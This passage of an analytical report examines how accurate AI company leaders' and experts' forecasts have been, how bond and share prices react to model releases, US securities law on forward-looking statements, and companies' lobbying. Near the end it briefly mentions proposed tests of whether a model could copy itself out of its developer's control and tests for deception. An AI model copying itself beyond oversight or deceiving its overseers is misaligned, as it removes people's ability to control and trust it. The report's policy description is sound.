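| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

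Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also misjudged how scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60 percent chance of AI solving such a problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. By November 2026 AI had solved two Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance of this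 happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. The panel's paper also noted that most of its forecasts predicted much less progress than laboratory leaders did, and at least on mathematics the leaders were more accurate.

Todd's conclusion has limits. He graded his own forecasts and chose which others to include. Most of the measures concern benchmarks and revenue, which AI companies work directly to raise. Cautious forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The forecasters' errors are also correlated. If a single trend speeds up, forecasters who assumed the old pace will be wrong on many measures at once, and anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will look skilled. Eighteen months of slower progress could have reversed the ranking.

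Applying Todd's rule of thumb to AGI would also be risky, because he drew it from forecasts over months and nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. If the rule did apply, "two to three years" could mean anything up to three times as long, and Hassabis's October forecast would cover late 2028 to late 2035.

Other evidence is consistent with Todd's results. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten predictions by an outside forecaster who had no product to sell but still underestimated how quickly AI would improve at video games. The forecaster had been 80 percent sure that no AI using only general-purpose software around the model would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game as well as a typical ten-year-old that year. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after several months of play, and in June Claude Fable finished another Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

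By contrast, the AI Futures Project, an independent forecasting group, overestimated the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised this estimate to roughly 75 percent in July. At the 65 percent pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario set in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Todd estimates the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent. The scenario was still more accurate than most expert surveys, and the group doesn't run an AI company, so an aggressive forecast doesn't have to come from a commercial motive.

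A broader study gives less reason to rank experts above other skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on risks to humanity, including AI, and later scored the short-range questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be about the third percentile on a normal curve.

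Neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat simple algorithms. Todd would also have done better by extending the recent trend than by adjusting it. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which may work badly when a field is speeding up. AI experts could see the acceleration more closely, but most of them underestimated it too.

### Six predictions by the companies' leaders

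These forecasts have a date and some way to check the result. They are a selection, so the number of hits and misses is weak evidence of how reliable each person is.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | missed; Anthropic got there about a year late |
| Amodei: a model may need level-three safeguards | March 2025 | end of 2025 | hit |
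| Hassabis: Isomorphic Labs has a drug in human trials | January 2025 | end of 2025 | missed |
| Altman: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" | January 2025 | end of 2025 | unclear |
| Altman: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | probably a hit, on OpenAI's own evidence |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | early 2027 | open |

Amodei said on March 10, 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), that he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of "the code" in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90 percent figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it held on many teams but not uniformly.

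Redwood, which had talked to Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase at the time. Counting every throwaway script would have brought the share nearer 90 percent, but few listeners would have understood the claim that way. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, also scores the forecast as false "in the relevant sense".

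Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of the company's code written by Claude above 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By early November, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) was reporting 90 percent. If the two figures measure the same thing, Amodei's forecast of 90 percent within three to six months took between 14 and 20 months to come true, around the slow end of Todd's rule. Redwood, which had criticised the forecast, guessed nine to 15 months and was probably a little early too.

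If Amodei meant all software, his forecast still hasn't come true. Pichai said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The figure for the industry as a whole was 47 percent in a survey by the software company JetBrains, according to Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026). Surveys and companies define AI-written code differently, but both figures are below 90 percent.

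Redwood also doubted that the measure meant much. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value, so AI's share of the code can rise much faster than engineers' useful output. Redwood guessed that a 90 percent share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. It still praised Amodei for making a forecast that people could check, and was more troubled by his reluctance to admit that the forecast had failed.

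At the same event, Amodei said Anthropic "may actually hit" AI safety level three that year, the point at which a model could help an unskilled person do dangerous biological work that normally takes a doctorate. Anthropic turned on the matching safeguards in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This forecast attracted far less attention than the one about code. Under the cheap-talk model, listeners have more reason to trust a statement like this, because it was unwelcome news for the company making it.

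Hassabis's forecast about drug trials is the clearest miss. At Davos in January 2025, he expected Isomorphic Labs to have a drug in clinical trials by the end of the year, but in October 2026 the company was still preparing its first application. Drug development depends on laboratory work and regulators as well as AI, which may explain why his forecast slipped further than Amodei's, even though Hassabis is the most cautious of the three leaders.

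Altman's forecast about agents is harder to judge. He wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. Programmers did start handing whole tasks to agents that year, and at Anthropic the amount of code merged per engineer began to rise. But people used AI for only about one work task in 18 by the end of 2025, so most companies can't have noticed much change. Because Altman wrote "may", he could also deny that he was wrong. Only one of five settled forecasts in the ledger had come true, but it collects the loudest predictions about AI, including Elon Musk's, so it probably makes forecasters look worse than they are.

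OpenAI did better with a narrower target. Altman said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information reported that Pachocki said OpenAI expected to meet the same target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

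OpenAI both wrote this definition and judged the result, and by then it knew what its agents could do. Its figures still make the claim believable. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents. Kahn describes the 3.1 figure as research output, but it measures how long the agents ran, regardless of what they found. OpenAI also disclosed that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Most interns need help too, so this is compatible with the goal, but it suggests that the next target, an AI researcher by March 2028, is much harder.

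The same figure is relevant to a newer forecast by Amodei, who predicted in January 2026 that AI would take over most of software engineers' work within six to twelve months, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*. The forecast period runs until January 2027, but if OpenAI's experience is typical, people were still steering much of the longer work in the summer of 2026.

The date Anthropic forecast for "powerful AI" is also months away. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. Amodei was less definite at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he gave a range of two to four years with 70 or 80 percent confidence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably meets the Nobel-level standard in mathematics, but nobody has shown the same for most other disciplines.

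Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That seems a fair account of his record, but a two-year margin is longer than the period most of the forecasts in the table cover.

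## How statements and releases reach investors

Investors have a lot of money at stake in the laboratories' forecasts and releases, and economists can measure their reactions through market prices. Several studies have found that bond and share prices move around the release of new models. Nobody seems to have shown the same for executives' forecasts of AGI, although people often assume that these forecasts move the market.

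### How AI news gets into prices

News about Google DeepMind affects investors mainly through Alphabet's share price. The price is an imprecise measure of the laboratory's prospects because most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising and cloud computing. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic makes it even less precise, since the stake gains value when Claude does well.

Before its IPO, Anthropic got a new valuation only when it raised money. Private investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and the IPO price valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Those two valuations don't show how investors reacted to any particular model or speech in between. Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic's value changes by the minute. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly making the company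 worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That 13 percent fall came within hours, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, so it may not reflect any news about Claude.

Anthropic's listing also means that more investors depend on its public statements. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the IPO shares for individual investors. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) explains that index funds will probably buy the shares too, which would put them into many Americans' retirement accounts. Someone with a retirement account has to rely on what the company makes public, while a fund negotiating a private round can ask to see the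 company's financial accounts and try an unreleased model.

OpenAI has no public share price, so traders respond to news about it by trading shares in listed companies that own part of it or supply it. Shares in SoftBank, one of its largest investors, fell about 10 percent on November 25, 2025, as investors worried that Gemini 3 would hurt OpenAI. AMD's shares rose about 24 percent on October 6, 2025, the day it announced a contract to sell chips to OpenAI.

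Bad news can also lower suppliers' share prices. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) mentions the best-known case, Nvidia's loss of $589 billion in market value on January 27, 2025. Press reports attributed the loss to R1, a capable and apparently cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, so a researcher who looked only at the release date would have missed the reaction.

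Lenders react too. A company that borrows to build data centres for an AI laboratory pays more interest if lenders doubt that the laboratory can pay its rent. If investors come to expect AI to change the whole economy, that should affect even US government bonds, which have no direct connection to any AI company.

### Three episodes in Alphabet's share price

To judge a single day, economists subtract the part of a share's movement that the wider market explains:

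abnormal return = share's return − β × market's return

Here β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. For Alphabet it is a little above 1.

On February 8, 2023, the day Reuters pointed out an error in Google's advertisement for Bard, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The S&P 500 fell about 1 percent that day, so Alphabet's abnormal return was roughly −6.5 percent.

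A wrong answer about a telescope can't by itself explain a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's value. Investors more plausibly took the error as a sign that Google wasn't ready to defend its search business. They also had reason to worry because Microsoft had shown its new Bing the day before and Google's event in Paris that morning offered little new. Part of the fall just reversed Alphabet's gain of more than 4 percent on February 7. By mid-May, after Google's developer conference, the shares were above their price before the error.

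Gemini 3 is the main example of a release that probably helped Alphabet's shares. The shares hardly moved on November 18, 2025, when Google released the model, and then rose about 14 percent in five trading days. The timing fits the idea that investors waited for outsiders to try it, but there were other possible causes. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had just disclosed a stake of more than $4 billion in Alphabet, the whole market was rising because investors had started to expect an interest rate cut, and on November 24 The Information reported that Meta was in talks to use Google's TPUs. Gemini 3 probably caused some of the rise, perhaps including most of the 3 percent gain on November 19, but no simple method can measure how much.

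The fall in Alphabet's shares on August 5, 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Nolan put it at around 5 percent in an article published while the market was open, and SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026), updated that evening, put it at more than 4 percent. Google had announced both Hassabis's move and Jeff Dean's departure that day. Investors also had older worries, including the late Gemini 3.5 Pro, the earlier departures and Alphabet's first negative cash flow.

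The older worries alone can't explain the fall, because investors already knew about them, but they may have made the new announcements look worse. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that Dean was a significant loss and described Hassabis's successor as a better manager than researcher. An investor who wanted Google to deliver products faster might have welcomed the successor but still sold shares over the loss of Dean, and the share price reflects only the sum of these reactions.

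### Thirty releases and the bond market

A study of many dates can be more reliable than a study of one, as long as other news doesn't systematically arrive on the same days. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses this approach to study US government bonds, and its July 2026 version covers 30 release dates.

They chose bonds because the payments are nearly certain. A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they value future money more. For a safe bond, mostly the second reason applies. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it to the end, and it falls when the price rises. In a textbook model, the yield after inflation is roughly

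r = ρ + γg + p − ½γ²σ²

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, σ is their uncertainty about that growth, and γ is how strongly they dislike risk and ups and downs. The term p is the yearly chance of an event after which savings are worthless, such as human extinction or an age in which everyone can have whatever they want.

If investors thought AI would make everyone richer, they would have less reason to save, so bonds would have to offer higher yields. Yields would also rise if investors feared extinction. Only greater uncertainty would push yields down. The obvious prediction is therefore that a major AI release should raise yields.

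Andrews and Farboodi listed the 31 major releases of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Two of these, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude, came out on the same day. Andrews and Farboodi measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and also from 15 days before to 15 after.

The windows overlap a lot. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025, so on an average trading day that year, about two of the shorter windows were open at once, and about four of the longer ones. To account for this, a regression treats each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of every nearby release. This works if releases have similar effects and those effects add up, but the paper describes it as an imperfect solution.

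Yields fell, on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so the paper also sorts them into good and bad news using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Forecasters there predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, handle a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved closer to the present around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Almost all of the fall in yields came from the 17 releases where the forecast moved closer.

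Andrews and Farboodi checked in three ways whether chance could have produced these results:

- They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the right number in each year, and counted how often the random dates gave a result as extreme as the real ones.
- They kept the release dates and slid the record of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for laboratories reacting to each other's releases, but it meant dropping every release after July 7, 2025, which leaves 22 dates.
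- They ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the rankings.

Each result is a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers often treat values under 0.05 as significant. The p-values are corrected for testing many maturities at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
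|---|---|---|---|
| All | random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| "Faster" | random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| "Faster" | shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| "Slower" | random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| "Slower" | shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All | compared rankings | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is fairly strong with the shorter window, especially for good news, but mostly weak with the longer one, as one might expect when each measurement includes another 30 days of unrelated news.

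Yields start falling before the releases, so the releases may not be the cause. Early access could explain the timing, since some outsiders do get models in advance. The evaluation group METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public. But yields would also fall early if bond traders and AI laboratories happened to be responding to the same conditions. The paper tries to rule this out by drawing its random dates only from days with other scheduled news, such as central bank meetings, inflation reports and big technology conferences. The result for "faster" releases held up for long-dated bonds.

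Leaving out any single date barely changes the estimated fall in bond yields. When certain groups of two or three dates are left out, yields still fall, but the result is no longer statistically significant. One of the dates, the release of GPT-4, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which disrupted the bond market for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

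The textbook model implies that each release made investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme event. With γ = 2, the average release would have cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points. It's hard to believe that investors watched AI improve for three years and concluded that the economy would grow 1.5 points a year more slowly. Andrews and Farboodi also find the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives.

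One possible explanation for falling yields is that the gains from AI go mostly to people who own shares. If people who buy safe bonds expect their own wages to suffer, they will save more, and yields can fall even while the economy grows faster. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier. They save a larger part of their income than others do, and some of that money goes into government bonds.

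A third explanation concerns the government's finances. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity grew 0.1 points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They calculate that growth 0.1 points faster would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points, though they give 101 later in the same post. In an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's data, ten-year yields fell nine basis points over fifteen days. Using the 70-point figure, investors would have to expect only about 0.013 points of extra growth to produce that fall, which is far easier to believe.

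But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around releases in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should fall if AI were making US debt safer. The calculation by Kung and colleagues also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, and Congress used the surpluses of the late 1990s for tax cuts.

None of this explains why yields did not rise after the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around "slower" releases, compared with 1.3 around "faster" ones. Most of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, and the forecast was already above 95 percent after that, so it is weak evidence about later models.

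### Open models and company shares

Björkegren found a more awkward problem by adding open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to the sample. These come from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases, with a window of 15 trading days before and after each one.

Thirty-year yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The average over all 47 releases was close to zero. The rise around open releases is less certain, since in some tests it doesn't stand out from the general trend. The difference between the two groups is more robust.

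If bond traders were reacting to AI progress itself, open and closed models should move yields in the same direction, because the technology is much the same. Björkegren tested other explanations for the difference, including how good the models were, how far they trailed the best models, and whether they came from China, but none explained it. The direction of the Metaculus forecast, which matters a great deal in Andrews and Farboodi's results, didn't explain it either. Among closed models alone, the estimates point in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's results but are very imprecise.

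One possible explanation is investment. Many companies can build on an open model, and if they borrow to do so, interest rates rise. Closed models might instead concentrate profits in a few companies. With so few dates, the pattern could also be a coincidence of timing. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek to their list, so the disagreement depends partly on which open models one counts.

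Shares, by contrast, showed no consistent reaction in Andrews and Farboodi's study, whether in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines which companies gain relative to others. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI usage, to estimate how closely each company's share price follows the weekly growth in that usage. It then compares the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed.

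Shares in the most exposed companies did 1.7 percent better over the five trading days after 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.9 percent, which was only marginally significant. The gap was smaller after 36 releases by other developers. Here, too, prices started to move before the release.

Even in weeks without a major release, the exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 0.34 percent. The releases therefore seem to account for somewhat more than one point of the 1.7.

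The ranking of companies is also odd. AppLovin, which sells software for mobile advertising, ranked as the most exposed company in the S&P 500, and the chip maker AMD was among the most negatively exposed. Borri and colleagues see this as proof that their measure captures more than the technology sector. Each company's rank is based on an average of many overlapping 13-week estimates, but together these cover only about two years, so chance may still affect the ranking. The findings about shares are consistent with each other if a new model mainly changes which companies investors expect to profit from AI. Share prices would then move relative to each other, while the index as a whole would stay roughly unchanged.

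### Words without a release

All three studies measure investors' reactions to releases. A release comes with test scores, pricing, a blog post and often an executive's remarks, and the studies can't separate their effects. The drift before each release date could partly reflect hints and promises, but also leaks or unrelated news.

No published study appears to isolate how executives' statements about AGI affect investors. The closest thing to a natural test is a cautionary remark by Altman, who told reporters over dinner in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Nvidia fell 3.5 percent the following Tuesday, when the remark had already been public for days. Several newspapers blamed the remark, but they also blamed nerves before a speech by the head of the US central bank and a widely shared report from an MIT group, which found that 95 percent of organisations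 were getting no return from their AI projects.

It would be hard to do much better with daily prices. If a share typically moves by σ percent a day for unrelated reasons, then detecting an average effect of e percent takes about

n = (2σ / e)²

statements. With σ = 1.8 and an effect of 0.5 percent, that is 52 separate surprises, each on a day of its own. Economists who study central banks get around this by looking at the half hour around an announcement. Only about a thirteenth of the day's other news falls in that window, which reduces σ to about 0.5 and n to 4.

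Central banks announce their decisions at a fixed minute, but Hassabis's forecasts come out in podcasts, interviews and summaries of interviews, often recorded days earlier. The forecasts also tend to repeat what he said a month before, and a statement that everyone expects shouldn't move a price. They could still influence investors gradually, by making huge spending on data centres seem reasonable, but an event study would miss that effect.

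### What the law lets companies promise

US law makes it harder to sue over a forecast than over a statement of fact. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and product plans. Investors who lose money can't win a lawsuit over such a statement if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, they have to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Executives therefore read a disclaimer at the start of earnings calls.

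The protection covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes claims about the present and anything said in connection with an initial public offering. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, can still act.

Congress left out IPOs because buyers have no record of past reports or prices to compare with the company's promises. Under a separate rule, buyers can also sue the company over an important falsehood in the IPO's registration statement without showing that anyone meant to deceive them or was even careless. Ordinary fraud claims require proof that the speaker knew the truth or recklessly ignored it.

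In December 2026 the three companies stood in quite different positions.

| | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | listed since 2004 | listed since November 19, 2026 | private, with a confidential draft filing |
| Safe harbour for forecasts | yes | for new statements, but not for those tied to the IPO | none |
| Who can most easily sue | shareholders who can prove fraud | IPO buyers, over errors in the registration statement | private investors who can prove fraud |

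Alphabet has the most freedom. In May 2026, Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was already in use inside Google and would come out the following month. The release date was a plan, and missing it isn't fraud in itself. A shareholder would have to show that Pichai knew in May that Google couldn't meet it. Shareholders do sometimes sue over delays, as a group did in June 2025 after Apple postponed AI features it had promised for its assistant Siri.

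Companies must also be honest when they warn investors about risks. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over Google+, its former social network. The shareholders said Alphabet's reports had described data leaks as a possible risk when the company had already found one.

Anthropic's registration statement shows how these rules affect a company's tone. In it, Anthropic warns that its revenue growth will slow (EconoTimes, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow*, 2026). According to Franzen, the company also describes a future with millions of autonomous AI collaborators working on weeks-long tasks, and warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with them. Anthropic's notice of the filing (2026) gave the planned stock symbol and the banks' addresses but did not mention what Claude could do.

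Amodei was more expansive in the video for prospective investors, saying that if people get AI right, "we can create an age of miracles", Inquisitr reports. He added that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully. The safe harbour doesn't protect the "miracles" remark, because he made it to sell an IPO. Protection is hardly necessary, though, since courts usually dismiss claims over hopes too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Giving a date for "powerful AI" in the video would have been much riskier. Dealers must supply buyers with the prospectus for 25 days after an offering like this one, and companies tend to avoid forecasts until that period ends, which for Anthropic is around December 13.

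OpenAI also has to be careful because a company may not offer its shares to the public before it publicly files a registration statement, and a confidential draft doesn't count. Talk that stirs up interest in the shares can count as an offer. In 2004, Playboy printed an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google had to add the whole interview to its prospectus. Companies may keep giving customers the factual information they regularly provide, but the rule that allows this doesn't cover forecasts.

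OpenAI submitted its draft IPO paperwork in June 2026 and welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September. There is no public sign that the SEC objected, and a product launch aimed at customers is easier to defend than an interview about the company's value. Such remarks will matter more as the IPO approaches. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it "will be a public company in 2027" if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). When it announced the draft, OpenAI said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It didn't say which, but speaking freely about AGI may be one of them.

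Fraud law applies to private companies too. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The SEC had earlier fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which had told investors that its drive-through system took orders without human help when most orders needed it.

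All of these cases were about what a product could do at the time. The SEC doesn't appear to have charged anyone for predicting AGI too early. It would have trouble doing so because it would have to prove that the executive didn't believe the forecast, when experts' dates for AGI are decades apart and the companies define it differently. A statement such as Brockman's "I think we're there" is an opinion, which is generally unlawful only if the speaker doesn't believe it or misleads by leaving out facts. An executive who wants to impress investors therefore takes less legal risk by naming a year for AGI than by exaggerating what share of the company's code AI wrote last month.

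## How statements reach governments and legislators

Leaders of AI laboratories give governments much the same forecasts of AGI that they give investors. They may be seeking rules for testing models, limits on chip sales to China, faster permits for power plants or protection from state laws. Official texts rarely repeat a company's date for AGI. They more clearly reflect companies' reports of what their models can do or will soon be able to do, as well as ordinary lobbying over wording.

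### Routes from a company to a law

Testimony is the most public route. Lying to Congress is a crime, but that law, like fraud law, restrains claims about the present more than forecasts. Companies also respond to governments' written requests for comment, and anyone can read the responses.

Lobbyists in the United States must disclose their spending and the bills they worked on, but not what they said. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. Alphabet spends far more, though much of that money goes to lobbying on competition law and other matters unrelated to Google DeepMind. The companies and their leaders also fund election campaigns. Greg Brockman has helped fund Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who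 favour safeguards.

Summits bring executives and heads of government together. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Hassabis argued that AI rules work only if most countries agree to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement, although critics had called it unenforceable.

Private briefings are the hardest route to study. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis spent months describing a plan for regulating AI to the Trump administration, European officials and rival laboratories before he published it in July 2026. Outsiders have no transcript of those meetings, so they can't compare what he said in them with the published plan.

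Companies also give technical advice and sometimes let government scientists test a model before its release. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Testing lets officials see for themselves what a model does, without having to trust the speaker as they do with a forecast.

### What the companies asked for, and when

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed an agency that would license AI work above some level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted outside audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. He based his case on how badly the technology could go wrong, not on when AGI might arrive. Six days later, in *Governance of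 Superintelligence*, he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

OpenAI had asked for something different in Brussels. TIME reported in June 2023, from documents it obtained, that the company had urged EU officials a year earlier not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The two positions are compatible if future models are dangerous and current ones aren't, but they also suited OpenAI, because the strictest rules would apply to products it hadn't built yet.

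Amodei used a forecast more directly in July 2023, when he told the same subcommittee that within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He asked for a testing and auditing regime. Less than two years later, Anthropic turned on its level-three safeguards against this kind of risk. That roughly matches his forecast, although it doesn't show that Claude would have made an attack possible.

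In March 2025, all three companies answered the new administration's call for ideas for its AI Action Plan. By May, Altman had changed his request. He told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

| Company | Main requests, March 2025 | Forecast that went with them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | federal security tests of models, tighter chip export controls, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 |
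| OpenAI | relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, promotion of American AI abroad | AGI approaching, and China determined to lead by 2030 |
| Google | federal law in place of differing state laws, copyright exceptions, export rules that burden cloud companies less | no date for AGI |

Anthropic and OpenAI both described very capable AI as close, but Anthropic concluded that the government should test models, while OpenAI concluded that states shouldn't slow AI development. Predicting that such AI is close makes almost any request sound more urgent but gives little reason to prefer one request over another. Each company's requests also suited its business. Google sells cloud computing around the world, so it can lose customers because of export rules, while Anthropic had no chips to export.

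The plan, published in July 2025, included security testing of frontier models, as Anthropic wanted, and pressure on states with burdensome AI rules, as OpenAI and Google wanted. Both ideas had other supporters, so the overlap is weak evidence that the companies' submissions influenced the plan. It gave no date for AGI.

Amodei relied on his timeline again in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. He argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long to stop states from regulating AI, because it could fundamentally change the world within two. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many state officials and child-safety groups had also opposed the ban, and it would probably have failed without him.

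### Hassabis in July and October 2026

Hassabis has called for regulation for years, usually specifying what kind. In Delhi in February 2026, he called for "smart regulation" of "the real risks", according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). In an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that June, he added that regulation should be "fleet-footed".

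Hassabis was much more specific on July 14. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI was probably "only a few short years away" and called for urgent action. He proposed an American standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Laboratories would at first voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

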